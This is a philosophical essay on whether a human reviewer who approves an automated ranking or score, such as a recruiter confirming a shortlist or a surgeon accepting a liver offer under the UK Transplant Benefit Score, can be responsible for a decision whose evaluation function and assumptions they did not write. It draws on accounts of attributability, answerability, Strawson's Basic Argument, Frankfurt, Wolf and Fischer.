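# Whether a person can take responsibility for a decision whose evaluation function and assumptions they did not write

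## What does it mean to take responsibility for an automated output?

In moral philosophy, calling a person responsible for a decision can mean that it makes sense to attribute the decision to her, to ask for her reasons, or to praise or blame her. Most accounts say she can be blamed only if she knew, or should have known, what she was doing (the epistemic condition) and had suitable control over it (the control condition). Automated decision support makes both conditions harder to apply. Software now ranks job applicants, searches medical images for signs of cancer and estimates how likely a convict is to reoffend. Often a person has to approve the output before anyone acts on it, but someone else, or no one in particular, settled what counts in a candidate's or a patient's favour, and by how much. Philosophers disagree about whether the person who approves the output can take responsibility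 for the decision in more than name.

*Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) describes Susan, a recruiter at a large company who has many applications for one job. She wants gender balance and diversity, though she sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first, and she likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. If she read every application herself, she would judge by these values on the company's behalf. She does not have time, so she uses software that ranks the applicants. She understands roughly how it works, but not exactly how it weighs work experience against education and other skills, or how it treats a declared commitment to diversity. In a slightly adapted version of the case, the software gives her a ranked shortlist, and she can reorder it, remove names or ignore it. She looks at the first name, sees nothing wrong and confirms it.

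The recruiter is a reviewer, the person who confirms, changes or rejects an automated output before it takes effect. The ranking comes from an evaluation function, a rule that turns facts about a case into a score, ranking or recommendation, whether programmers wrote it or a learning algorithm fitted it to data. The function also depends on assumptions, such as what to predict, which data to rely on and which errors are worse. The recruiter chose neither the rule nor these assumptions, but they affect the ranking. The applicant who ranks first when the function predicts who will stay longest may rank lower, on the same files, when it predicts who will sell most in the first year.

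### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the new employee turns out badly, and a stronger applicant from further down the list complains. People who say the recruiter is responsible may mean any of three things. The decision is attributable to her if it expresses her own values and judgment, as a lenient judge's sentences express leniency. She is answerable for it if others can fairly ask her to explain and defend it, and accountable for it if she can fairly be blamed, praised or sanctioned.

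Very often one person is the answer to all of these questions, which is probably why everyday speech gets by with a single word. But the answers can be different people, as in Zeiser's example of a manager who takes the blame for an employee. The employee might, for instance, have chosen a bad supplier while the manager was away. The employee made the decision and is the one who can give the reasons for it, but the manager goes before the board and takes the criticism. In another of Zeiser's cases, someone who relied on opaque software may have no explanation to offer and still deserve blame for carelessness.

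Zeiser defines "answerability" as an ability to explain and justify, whereas Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defines it as being open to demands for justification. The recruiter may be answerable only in Smith's sense, because a rejected applicant can fairly ask her why the first name was chosen even if she can't explain it. Smith's definition seems better, because under Zeiser's a reviewer could escape answerability just by staying ignorant.

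These distinctions developed in stages, and not everyone accepts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces the split between attributability and accountability to an exchange between the philosophers Susan Wolf and Gary Watson. Wolf thought that attributing bad conduct to someone's "real self" was a superficial assessment. Watson replied that such attributions are not superficial, because they show what a person fundamentally values. He agreed with her that holding people responsible also involves making demands of them and treating them adversely when they fall short, which raises questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. David Shoemaker then added answerability in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011). Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, summarises his view that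 attributability evaluates character, answerability evaluates judgment and accountability evaluates regard for others, so someone can be responsible in one sense and not in another.

In her reply to Shoemaker, Smith argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, a person is responsible for something if and only if it is rationally connected to their evaluative judgments. Nobody can sensibly demand that I justify my height, for example, because it reflects no judgment of mine. Smith treats what Shoemaker calls accountability as answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others, and she denies that attributability without answerability is a form of responsibility.

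If Smith is right, the recruiter's case gets only slightly simpler, because we would still have to ask Smith's single question twice, once about her reliance on the list and once about the order of the applicants. She plainly judged that the list was good enough to go by, and it makes sense to ask her to justify that. It is much less clear that she judged the first applicant better than the fourth.

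Philosophers also disagree about what makes someone the author of a decision. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) also describes attributability as authorship, but sets modest conditions: the person was a cause of what happened, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. By that test the recruiter may well be the author of the hire, since she confirmed it freely and knew that someone would get the job. Zeiser sets a much stricter condition, that the decision reflect her own value judgments. People who doubt that a reviewer can be responsible have this stricter sense in mind, so "authorship" here means having made the judgment oneself, including the judgment about which standards apply. Porter and colleagues also hold that people can rightly be held accountable only for what is attributable to them, whereas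 Zeiser allows that the right person to blame sometimes did not make the decision. For Porter and colleagues, then, the manager who takes the blame either is an author, perhaps through poor supervision, or is the wrong person to blame.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) places answerability before blame. An answerable person first owes an answer for what she did. If she can justify or excuse it, that blocks the usual route from answerability to blame. If she can do neither, she may be blameworthy. A recruiter with a good answer has therefore been answerable all along without being blameworthy.

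### Taking responsibility, and authorising what one did not compose

Everything so far concerns being responsible, which is different from taking responsibility. A person takes responsibility when she accepts or assumes it by her own attitude or declaration. A driver who denies causing a crash may be responsible for it without taking responsibility. A parent who pays for a window her child broke takes responsibility, though she may have done nothing wrong.

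Taking responsibility can mean several things. *Moral Entanglement* distinguishes accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling obligations. After the bad hire, the recruiter might write to the complaining applicant that the mistake was hers, promise to reread the rejected files, or reread them. She could reread them while sincerely denying that the mistake was hers. *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* goes further and suggests that it is conceptually possible to make oneself responsible, by an act of will, for something one would not otherwise have been responsible for, such as the action of one's child or one's country. The results of AI systems have since become another candidate, and Boll (2024), in *The Pluralist View of Taking Responsibility*, still treats it as an open question what an agent does when she takes responsibility. So when the recruiter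 signs off on the hire, she might be acknowledging a responsibility she already has, creating one she lacked, or doing neither.

She is also signing a judgment that she did not compose. To compose it, she would have had to compare the applicants and work out who was best and why. Her signature authorises the existing judgment, giving it the force of a decision. Organisations depend on this kind of authorisation. When a minister authorises a plan that civil servants drafted, for example, hardly anybody finds it strange that the minister then defends it in parliament.

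However, authorisation can be more or less substantial. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) requires more than a signature. The person authorising an action must have access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. A record may show who signed but not the grounds they accepted. The paper does not require an executive to reconstruct every operation of the model, which it considers neither feasible nor necessarily informative. It also notes that different people may order the system, keep its evidence up to date, approve its use and act on its output. The recruiter's company very likely divides the work in a similar way.

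*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) divides the process differently, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A prediction has to meet standards of accuracy and fairness, and a recommendation has to have proper grounds. A decision is assessed by whether the person adopted the recommendation by judgment or by reflex, and whether she could in fact have overridden it. Execution raises questions of authority and reversibility. The book concludes that when someone adopts a recommendation without judgment, whoever is answerable for the recommendation is answerable for the decision. Some will find this too generous to reviewers, since taken alone it could let them shift answerability to others by not thinking. But it is compatible with holding reviewers answerable for their thoughtlessness.

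*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that a provenance record disclosing AI assistance can establish that AI took part without establishing whether a person owns the resulting judgment. The recruiter's file might state truthfully that the company used a ranking tool and that a human approved the result. Two companies could keep identical files even if one recruiter had thought hard about the list and the other had not read past the first line.

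### What she might be responsible for

Porter and colleagues analyse responsibility through the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and the occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. Arguments about reviewers often leave the occurrence vague. In the recruiter's case there are at least four candidates:

- The act of confirming. She pressed the button, nobody forced her, and she could have done something else.
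- Her practice of relying on the system. She uses the list for every vacancy, and she either checks it now and then against her own reading of the files or never does.
- The verdict with its reasons, that is, the judgment that this applicant is the best of the field, on account of these qualities weighed in this way.
- The outcome. One person has a job, the others do not, and the company lives with the result.

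A person can be responsible for one of these without being responsible for the others. But responsibility for the practice can make her indirectly responsible for the outcome. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain that a person is indirectly responsible for an outcome when she is directly responsible for something else that led to it, such as her own ignorance or loss of control. If the recruiter ignored months of odd rankings, a bad hire may be her fault even though nothing looked odd on the day. If she had good grounds to trust the tool, she is not responsible for the hire in this way.

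The verdict is a harder case. Baum and colleagues offer the useful idea that people are responsible for an action under a description. They start from a view, which they credit to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, that a single action can fall under many descriptions. For example, someone moves her finger once, and in doing so flicks a switch, turns on the light and, through a freak fault that nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes the neighbour. She is responsible for the action as a flicking of the switch but not, directly, as an electrocution, because she could not have known that it was one.

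Baum and colleagues then turn to a human resources manager, Herbert, and an applicant, April, who is a Black woman. The hiring system recommends excluding April because of a bias against Black women. The system has accreditation, and Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias. He follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April's application, so he may answer for the rejection. He is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her, and so, Baum and colleagues conclude, he is not morally responsible for discriminating. (They mean accountability, the sense tied to praise and blame.)

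This is narrower than a general excuse from ignorance, because it depends on what Herbert was in a position to know. If an explanation had shown him that the ranking depended on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might have recognised a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, and he would then have had reason to distrust the result. The weakness is that Baum and colleagues do not settle which descriptions are relevant, suggesting only that a person's role helps to determine them. Treating applicants fairly is presumably part of an HR manager's role, which is why "discriminating against April" is a relevant description and why it is uncomfortable that Herbert is not responsible for it.

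The recruiter's click can likewise be described in many ways. She knows that she is confirming the top name. It is less certain that she is choosing the best applicant, since she may think of it more as accepting a reasonable one. She may also be letting two extra years of experience outweigh a better degree without knowing it. And by confirming the first name, she rejects the eleventh, whose file she may never have opened.

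### The strict thesis and the permissive thesis

Two simple theses give opposite answers about whether she is responsible. On the strict thesis, a person is responsible for a decision only if she made the judgment behind it herself, including the judgment about which standards apply. On the permissive thesis, she is responsible if she could have rejected the output but let it stand.

A case in Alrawashdeh's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (2023) makes the strict thesis appealing but supports only a weaker claim. A triage nurse sorts emergency patients by hospital guidelines. A woman in her early twenties comes in with chest pain, the guidelines class her as low risk because of her age and sex, and she has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh argues that if the guidelines were flawed, the fault lies with the people who created them, since the nurse applied them correctly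 and would have breached his professional duties by doing otherwise. Alrawashdeh calls the guideline-writers' decision original and the nurse's derivative, and says that responsibility for derivative decisions often, though not necessarily, traces back to whoever made the original one. The strict thesis says that it always does, which would also cover referees and judges, who apply rules that others made. Zeiser does not accept the strict thesis either, since he thinks that endorsing someone else's values can make a decision one's own.

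The permissive thesis is appealing because we need to find someone responsible. When many people have contributed to a system, it can be hard to say which of them, if any, is responsible for a particular bad result. Baum and colleagues argue that a human who receives each recommendation and can reject it is at least one easily identifiable candidate for direct responsibility. But they don't claim that this person is always responsible. Herbert could have rejected the recommendation, and on their account he was still not responsible for the discrimination. A defender of the permissive thesis has to say either that Baum and colleagues are wrong about Herbert or that he is responsible only for something less than discriminating.

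The strict thesis makes authorship necessary for responsibility, and the permissive thesis makes the power to override sufficient. The recruiter can override the system but did not write its evaluation function or assumptions, so the two theses cannot both be right about her. They could both be wrong, because perhaps she needs more than the power to override but less than authorship. If the strict thesis is right, and the people who built the system also fail to meet the conditions for responsibility, the result is what Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, describes (and goes on to dispute) as a responsibility gap, harm for which no one is morally responsible.

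Each thesis also changes with the sense of "responsibility" it uses and with what the person is supposed to be responsible for. Many people would at least consider the strict claim that, since she did not write the standards, the verdict does not express her values. It is also a strict claim that, since she did not write the standards, nobody may blame her for confirming a list she never read, but this sounds like an excuse.

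## Which judgments are made before the output reaches the reviewer?

Much of the selection is done before the recruiter opens her shortlist. It depends on what the software predicts, which data it uses, how much each factor counts and where the list stops. People decided some of these points, and a default setting or a shortage of data determined the others.

### What the software predicts, and from what

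A company wants good employees, but software can't look for them until somebody defines a good employee by something the company records, such as a manager's rating after the first year, length of service, or sales. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, call what people really want to know the construct and what the software predicts the target. In their experience, developers can almost never measure the construct itself. They also argue that the target often matters more for fairness than the inputs do, although most people look at the inputs. If hiring software predicts the ratings of biased managers, a recruiter has less reason to be reassured that it ignores age and sex.

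The choice of target also determines which records are used. A rating records one manager's opinion, and length of service doesn't distinguish someone who left out of boredom from someone who left because their partner moved abroad. The company has both only for people it hired. If it never hired anyone without a degree, its records can't show how such a person would have done.

The data about the applicants raise similar problems. The software might look for a commitment to diversity by searching cover letters for certain words. An applicant who has spent ten years mentoring refugees but doesn't use those words would then get no credit for that work.

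### How much each factor counts

Suppose the software marks applicants out of ten for experience and skills. Applicant A has 8 for experience and 5 for skills, and applicant B has 5 and 9. If experience has a weight of 0.7 and skills a weight of 0.3, A scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 and B scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2, so A comes first. With the same files but weights of 0.4 and 0.6, A scores 6.2 and B scores 7.4, so B comes first.

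If the weight on experience is w and the weight on skills is 1 − w, A scores 8w + 5(1 − w), or 5 + 3w, and B scores 5w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 4w. The scores are equal when w is 4/7, or about 0.57. Above that A leads, and below it B leads. A is three marks ahead on experience and B is four marks ahead on skills, so the weights determine which lead is worth more. A recruiter might have a view about how much each should count, but if she sees only that A is first, she can't tell whether the ranking fits her view.

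The marks also depend on a choice, because someone had to decide what earns an 8. Suppose the weight on experience is 0.6, which puts A ahead by 6.8 to 6.6. If the marking scheme had given less credit for long service, so that A got 7 for experience instead of 8, B would have led by 6.6 to 6.2. The weights would be the same in both cases, so even a recruiter who had asked for and approved them could have missed the choice that decided the order.

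Weights don't always matter, though. An applicant who scores 4 on both ranks below A and B whatever the weights are. Weights matter when applicants are good at different things, which is probably usual near the top of a shortlist.

### Where the line falls

Some systems sort cases into two groups instead of ranking them. Imagine that the company also has software that estimates the probability, p, that an application contains a false qualification, and flags some applications for a background check. It can go wrong in two ways. A miss lets a fraud through, at a cost M, and a false alarm puts an honest applicant under suspicion, at a cost F. The expected cost of not flagging an application is p × M, and the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × F. The software should therefore flag it when

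p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (M + F) > F, and so

p > F / (M + F)

The threshold for flagging an applicant is F / (F + M), where F is the harm done by a false alarm and M is the harm done by a miss. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A threshold of 0.10 implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the estimates are accurate, about nine in ten of the applicants just above that threshold have done nothing wrong. A threshold of 0.25 implies that a miss is only three times as bad, and an applicant with a probability of 0.2, who would be flagged at 0.10, would go through without a check.

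This calculation assumes that correct results do no harm, that p is reliable and that a false alarm harms everyone equally, though a week's delay may hurt an unemployed applicant far more than one who already has a job. Whoever sets the threshold may not consider these harms at all, and may choose 0.10 because it produces about as many checks as the staff can handle. The effect on applicants is the same as if someone had judged one mistake nine times as bad as the other.

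A shortlist has a threshold too. If the software shows the recruiter ten names, the cut-off is the tenth-highest score, so whether an applicant reaches the recruiter depends partly on who else applied.

### What the reviewer never sees

The recruiter can reorder her list or remove names from it, but this affects only the people on it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, mentions employers who set minimum qualifications for a job and use software to reject everyone without them. If the recruiter's company does this, she won't see an applicant who lacks the qualifications but learned the same skills in the army. She could find him by ignoring the list and reading all the files, but she uses the software because she has no time for that. The list also leaves out other options, such as advertising the post again or splitting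 it between two part-timers.

Facts can also be lost when a form has no place for them. The same chapter describes an automated system that decided which sick people should get a state-funded caregiver. One field was for foot problems. An assessor visited a person and recorded none, because the person was an amputee. Anyone who approved the result from a screen would have read a literally accurate answer and badly misunderstood the person's condition.

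This poses a difficulty for the permissive thesis, because the power to reject an output is less useful when the reviewer can't see the better alternative. She can't object to an omission she has no way of noticing, though whether she has to know about all of this before she can be responsible is a separate question.

### Recommendations and bare scores

One way to try to keep values out of software is to have it report facts and leave the decision to a person. Zeiser distinguishes prescriptive systems, which recommend a course of action, from descriptive systems, which supply information that could support several. The recruiter's ranking, read as advice on whom to hire, is prescriptive. It presupposes an aim, a view of which means are available and appropriate, and a way of weighing costs and side effects. Software that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous is descriptive, since the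 doctor may remove the mole, monitor it or do nothing. COMPAS, which estimates the risk that an offender will reoffend, is also descriptive because it gives a score without recommending a sentence.

Whether an output is a description or a recommendation depends partly on how people use it. A judge who detained everyone with a score above seven would be treating a descriptive score as a recommendation.

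Descriptive systems do leave more to the person, but Zeiser denies that they are free of values. He draws on an argument in the philosophy of science that goes back to Richard Rudner and was developed further by Heather Douglas. Scientists have to decide how strong the evidence for a claim must be before they accept it, and that depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, people reasonably want better evidence that a drug is safe than that a paint is washable. The label "potentially cancerous" involves the same kind of decision, because it depends on a threshold, and any threshold implies a judgment about how bad a miss would be compared with a false alarm.

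If the tool reports only a probability, such as a 20 per cent risk of reoffending, the judge can apply her own threshold. That takes one value judgment out of the software, but others remain, as the philosopher Justin Biddle, whom Zeiser follows here, argues about machine learning in general. Developers have to decide exactly what to predict, how to sample and prepare the data, and whether the output should meet some standard of fairness. If they count any new arrest as reoffending, people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may get higher scores than people elsewhere who behave the same way. Counting only convictions would miss the crimes that nobody prosecutes. Developers also have to decide whether the model is accurate enough to release, which depends on what will happen to people if it is wrong.

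Some of these choices are careless rather than deliberate. Zeiser discusses a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. He attributes this largely to unrepresentative training data, and doubts that anyone intended it. But he agrees with Biddle that there is no neutral way to correct the data, because deciding what makes a set of faces representative means taking a view on past wrongs, present prejudice and what diversity requires.

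One could object that doctors also rely on clinical trials whose designers decided how much evidence was enough, and hardly anyone says this makes the doctors' decisions less their own. Zeiser accepts that some outsourcing is unavoidable, but argues that machine learning involves value judgments at many steps and that developers often make them by intuition, without a formal method. This is only partly convincing, since laboratory science also depends on a lot of craft that textbooks don't record. How much the person still has to decide after receiving the output probably matters more. A doctor who learns that a mole may be cancerous still has a hard decision to make with her patient, whereas a recruiter given a ranked list can accept the ranking with one click.

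### Functions that nobody wrote

Weights such as 0.7 and 0.3 look deliberately chosen, and sometimes they are. Officials may write the eligibility rules for a benefit, for instance, and programmers then turn those rules into software. But *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that programmers may end up making policy themselves where the written rules are vague.

Other functions come from past decisions. Developers might collect thousands of essays graded by teachers and use a learning algorithm to find a rule that gives similar grades, whether or not it contains the weights the teachers had in mind. Zeiser describes a neural network that predicts which therapy physicians would choose for a patient with breast cancer. It gives each option a probability, which doctors can read as a recommendation. He observes that this replaces the question of what doctors should do with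 one about what they have done.

Suppose the recruiter's software learned from her predecessors, half of whom gave experience a weight of 0.8 and half a weight of 0.3. The first group would have hired A and the second group B. If the algorithm settled on roughly the average, 0.55, it would put B first, by 6.8 to 6.65, using a weight that none of them had used. If A asked why experience counts for 0.55, the company could explain how the algorithm produced that number, but nobody could say why it was the right one, because nobody had judged that it was. Real learned functions are often much more complicated, and may contain nothing that a recruiter would recognise as the weight of experience.

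Such a function has no author in the strict sense, so under the strict thesis there is nobody to hold responsible. But someone chose to imitate the earlier recruiters, and chose which years of their decisions to include. If those recruiters undervalued women, the software will probably do the same, and whoever chose to imitate them made a mistake.

A learning algorithm can also use outcomes instead of decisions, as when a lender looks for patterns in who repaid past loans. People then choose which outcome to use, and the weights come largely from the data. The formula that decides who is offered a liver in the UK is one example.

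### The UK liver score

*Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) is the current policy of NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation in the UK. It uses a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to rank most adults waiting for a liver from a donor who died by brain death. The formula takes 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor and estimates how long each patient would survive with the liver on offer and how long without a transplant. The patient with the biggest difference between the two comes first.

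According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the NHS chose this aim after considering whether to give livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most extra life. The charity says a different person would receive the liver under each goal. A working group recommended the goal of most extra life, or "benefit", in November 2014, and the scheme started in March 2018.

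However, Narayanan and colleagues explain that the formula counts only the extra life within the next five years, apparently because its developers had only five years of follow-up data. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for 4 years without a transplant and 40 with one, a gain of 36 years. A 65-year-old would live for 1 year without and 15 with, a gain of 14. If only the first five years count, the younger patient gains 1 year and the older patient gains 4, which reverses their order. A patient group pointed out this problem in 2015, before the scheme began.

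*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia, Webb and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much age affects a patient's score. The study combined records of patients at the Scottish transplant unit with synthetic data and calculated scores for two age groups whose liver disease was equally severe by the usual measure. The median score was 706 for patients aged 25 to 49 and 1,317 for patients aged 60 or over. Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 861 days for the younger group and 263 for the older. Predicted survival with a transplant was almost the same, at 1,573 and 1,599 days, and could hardly have differed much because the prediction covers only five years, or about 1,826 days.

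These are modelled scores, and Attia and colleagues warn that the short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the formula's predictions inaccurate. But actual waiting times also show younger patients at a disadvantage. In 2023 the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger people were waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60. The gap had been around 40 days before the new scheme, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. Narayanan and colleagues quote a liver specialist who told the Financial Times that patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The modelling by Attia and colleagues suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, that many younger patients would have to be very ill before an offer became likely, while some older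 patients could reach the same score before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant.

The scheme has a serious defence. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that fewer people died on the waiting list in its first two years and that survival after transplantation did not get worse. Later figures are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, reports that between 6 and 12 per cent of patients in each yearly group since the scheme began died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Before the scheme, the figure was 10 or 11 per cent.

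The working group had chosen to prioritise benefit over treating the sickest first. Someone could reasonably prefer something close to the second goal, and put a patient who will die within months before one who can wait, even if the one who can wait has more to gain in the long run. Narayanan and colleagues argue that the score mostly measures how soon people would die without a transplant, because expected survival after one is nearly the same for most groups under the five-year limit. If they are right, a limit that the developers adopted because of the data they had undid much of a choice that a committee had made on ethical grounds. It is hard to say who, if anyone, decided that younger patients should wait longer.

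Parts of the formula also reflect judgment rather than data alone. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records that, after statisticians updating the formula got some unexpected results, an advisory group agreed to change the registration year that the model used as its baseline. In the new estimates, whether the patient was in hospital was one of the statistically significant factors for patients without cancer. That factor was set to zero in May 2023 after committee discussions, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's ninety-month review.

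The surgeon, who is the reviewer here, sees very little of the judgments made before a liver is offered. NHS Blood and Transplant makes the surgeon responsible for deciding whether to accept an organ, and allows 45 minutes for each offer. But if the offer names a patient, the surgeon may accept the liver only for that patient. Patients who weigh over 20 kilograms more or less than the donor never enter the ranking. Before the ranking, a random draw sends about one liver in ten to a separate list for patients with less common conditions, ordered mostly by waiting time. Software faults can also change which patients appear. According to the NHS Blood and Transplant review, an untested change in September 2019 affected the number of patients who came up for named offers, and took eight days to remove.

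The scheme has been under formal review. In a joint statement in April 2025, patient charities asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for the NHS to share it openly (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). By September there was a draft report. Its recommendations, as described in PSC Support's response, *NLOS*, include a score based on need, an appeals process, a tool for calculating scores and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support represents people with a liver disease that doctors usually diagnose in their twenties or thirties. The policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 still uses the Transplant Benefit Score, with the patient's age among its inputs. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* web page still described the score as the way it matches livers to patients.

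## Must a person have written the standards they judge by?

The recruiter did not write the standards in her software, but she did not write all of her own either. Her wariness of workaholics, for example, may come from having a father who was never home. Even if she read every application herself, she would still use standards she got from other people and events. This is the main objection to the strict thesis, which requires her to have made even the judgment about which standards apply. She needs some further standard to make that judgment, and if she keeps tracing her standards back, she will eventually reach one she never chose.

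### The Basic Argument

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, takes this thought as far as it will go, and concludes that nobody is ever truly responsible for anything. His Basic Argument, slightly shortened, runs as follows:

1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, which includes her preferences, values and ideals.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for how she is mentally, at least in certain respects.
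3. To be truly responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in making herself so.
4. But she can't make a reasoned choice about how to be unless she already has some principles to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for the choice, she must be truly responsible for those principles, so she must have chosen them too.
6. Choosing them took earlier principles, which she must also have chosen, and so on without end.
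7. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Suppose the recruiter decided to be wary of workaholics after a colleague collapsed at his desk. The collapse gave her a reason only because she already cared more about people's health than about their output. Perhaps she chose that priority too, at twenty, because of something she cared about at nineteen. If we go back far enough, we reach values she took from her parents as a small child, without choosing them.

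Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he argues that what they try to change, and how far they succeed, depend on how they already are. His argument doesn't depend on determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, because if chance shaped part of the recruiter's character, she didn't choose that part either.

The philosopher Robert Kane tries to meet the demand for self-creation. He argues that people make themselves when duty and desire conflict and nothing settles the outcome in advance. Strawson replies that the outcome then depends partly on chance and partly on the character the person already had, so someone who chooses well seems merely lucky.

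If people were responsible only for decisions in which they had written every standard they relied on, the recruiter would have an excuse even on the days when she read every file. So would the engineers who built the software, the manager who bought it and the applicant who lied about his degree. The argument therefore gives no reason to excuse reviewers in particular.

A defender of the strict thesis could require only that a person choose the standards for the decision in hand, and let her choose them by values she inherited. A recruiter who works out for herself how much experience should count would then meet this requirement, and one who accepts the software's weighting would not. But the defender needs a reason to stop the regress after one step. If values a recruiter never chose are good enough for choosing a weighting, it isn't clear why they aren't good enough for judging that a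 ready-made weighting will do. The defender would have to explain the difference by how the standards are related to her, since it is no longer enough to point out that someone else made them.

Strawson uses the story of heaven and hell to explain what he means by "truly responsible". If people had this kind of responsibility, it would at least make sense to say that they could justly be punished with eternal torment or rewarded with eternal bliss for what they did. In a later chapter, *The Bounds of Freedom*, he accepts that people can be fully responsible in another important sense without having made themselves. This sense is compatibilist, meaning that people could be responsible in this way even if determinism were true. He denies only that this kind of responsibility can make punishment ultimately just.

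Gogoshin (2024) notes in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* that philosophers widely regard answerability as safe from arguments like Strawson's. Such arguments threaten basic desert, the idea that a person who understood the moral status of what she did deserves blame just for having done it, whether or not the blame does any good. So a rejected applicant could fairly ask for the recruiter's reasons even if Strawson were right.

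Strawson nevertheless thinks that most people have true responsibility in mind, and reports that in fifteen years only two of his students rejected the argument. Hartman replies in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some of our common-sense ideas support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it. For instance, we may pity a man whose cruel childhood made him cruel and still blame him for hitting a dog.

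Gogoshin also describes a more practical reply from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett thinks we cannot work out how far a person made herself, and do not need to. On his view, we hold people responsible, within limits, and they behave more responsibly as a result. Holding the recruiter responsible might well make her read more files, but it would not show that the judgments in the software were hers. Showing that requires an account of what makes a value someone's own if she did not create it.

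### Identifying with a value, and being able to correct it

Harry Frankfurt looks for the answer in the desires people have about their own desires. Suppose the recruiter notices that she is drawn to applicants from her old university and wishes that this didn't influence her. She also wants a balanced team, and she wants that desire to guide her. Frankfurt calls the wish for a particular desire to guide one's actions a second-order volition. If the recruiter chooses out of loyalty to her university, she acts on a desire that she rejects. On Frankfurt's account, she acts of her own free will when she acts on her desire for balance, which she identifies with.

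She may have got the ideal of balance from her mother, but for Frankfurt that makes no difference. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Toward Post Cartesian Theology Part 4* (2007), he writes that people become responsible for their character by taking responsibility for it. They do this by identifying with some of their attitudes and dispositions, whether or not they caused themselves to have them.

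This rejects the third step of Strawson's argument, but second-order volitions have a history too. If the recruiter absorbed her ideal of balance as uncritically as her loyalty to the university, it isn't obvious why the ideal should represent her any more than the loyalty does. Frankfurt can reply that a person has to commit to some values, and that the ones she endorses are the best candidates for being her own. That is reasonable as long as nothing went badly wrong in how she came to endorse them.

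Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, describes JoJo, the son of a brutal dictator. He grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he sends people to prison or to the torture chamber on a whim. He is exactly the kind of man he wants to be, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to see that what he does is wrong. She concludes that responsibility requires sanity as well as acting on one's deepest values. By sanity she means the ability to know the facts and to know right from wrong.

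She also uses sanity to answer the demand for self-creation. Sane people didn't create themselves, but they can recognise their bad values and try to correct them, so they aren't stuck with the values their parents gave them. Oddly, this implies that if one family trains its children to be honest and another trains its own just as thoroughly to be cruel, the honest children may be responsible for what they do and the cruel ones not.

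Wolf relied on what she took to be most people's reaction to JoJo. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), David Faraci and David Shoemaker found that experimental data on people's reactions do not seem to support her. Those people could be wrong about JoJo, but then Wolf can't use intuition as evidence that he has an excuse. Her idea that people should be able to correct their own standards doesn't depend entirely on his case, though, and we can still ask whether people can correct standards that come from a supplier.

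### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask instead how the action came about. Fischer's *Precis of My Way* (2010) introduces their account with two drivers who both steer right and go right. The first has a normal car and could have gone left. The second has a car with a steering fault she doesn't know about, which would have made it veer right even if she had tried to go another way. Both drivers guide their cars, and so have what Fischer calls guidance control. The driver of the normal car also has regulative control, the power to make the car go a different way. Fischer argues that responsibility requires only guidance control.

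The permissive thesis says that the power to reject an output is enough to make a reviewer responsible. If Fischer is right, that power isn't necessary. Suppose the recruiter's "reject" button was broken, but she never found out because she looked at the first name and confirmed it for her own reasons. She could be just as responsible for confirming it as if the button had worked.

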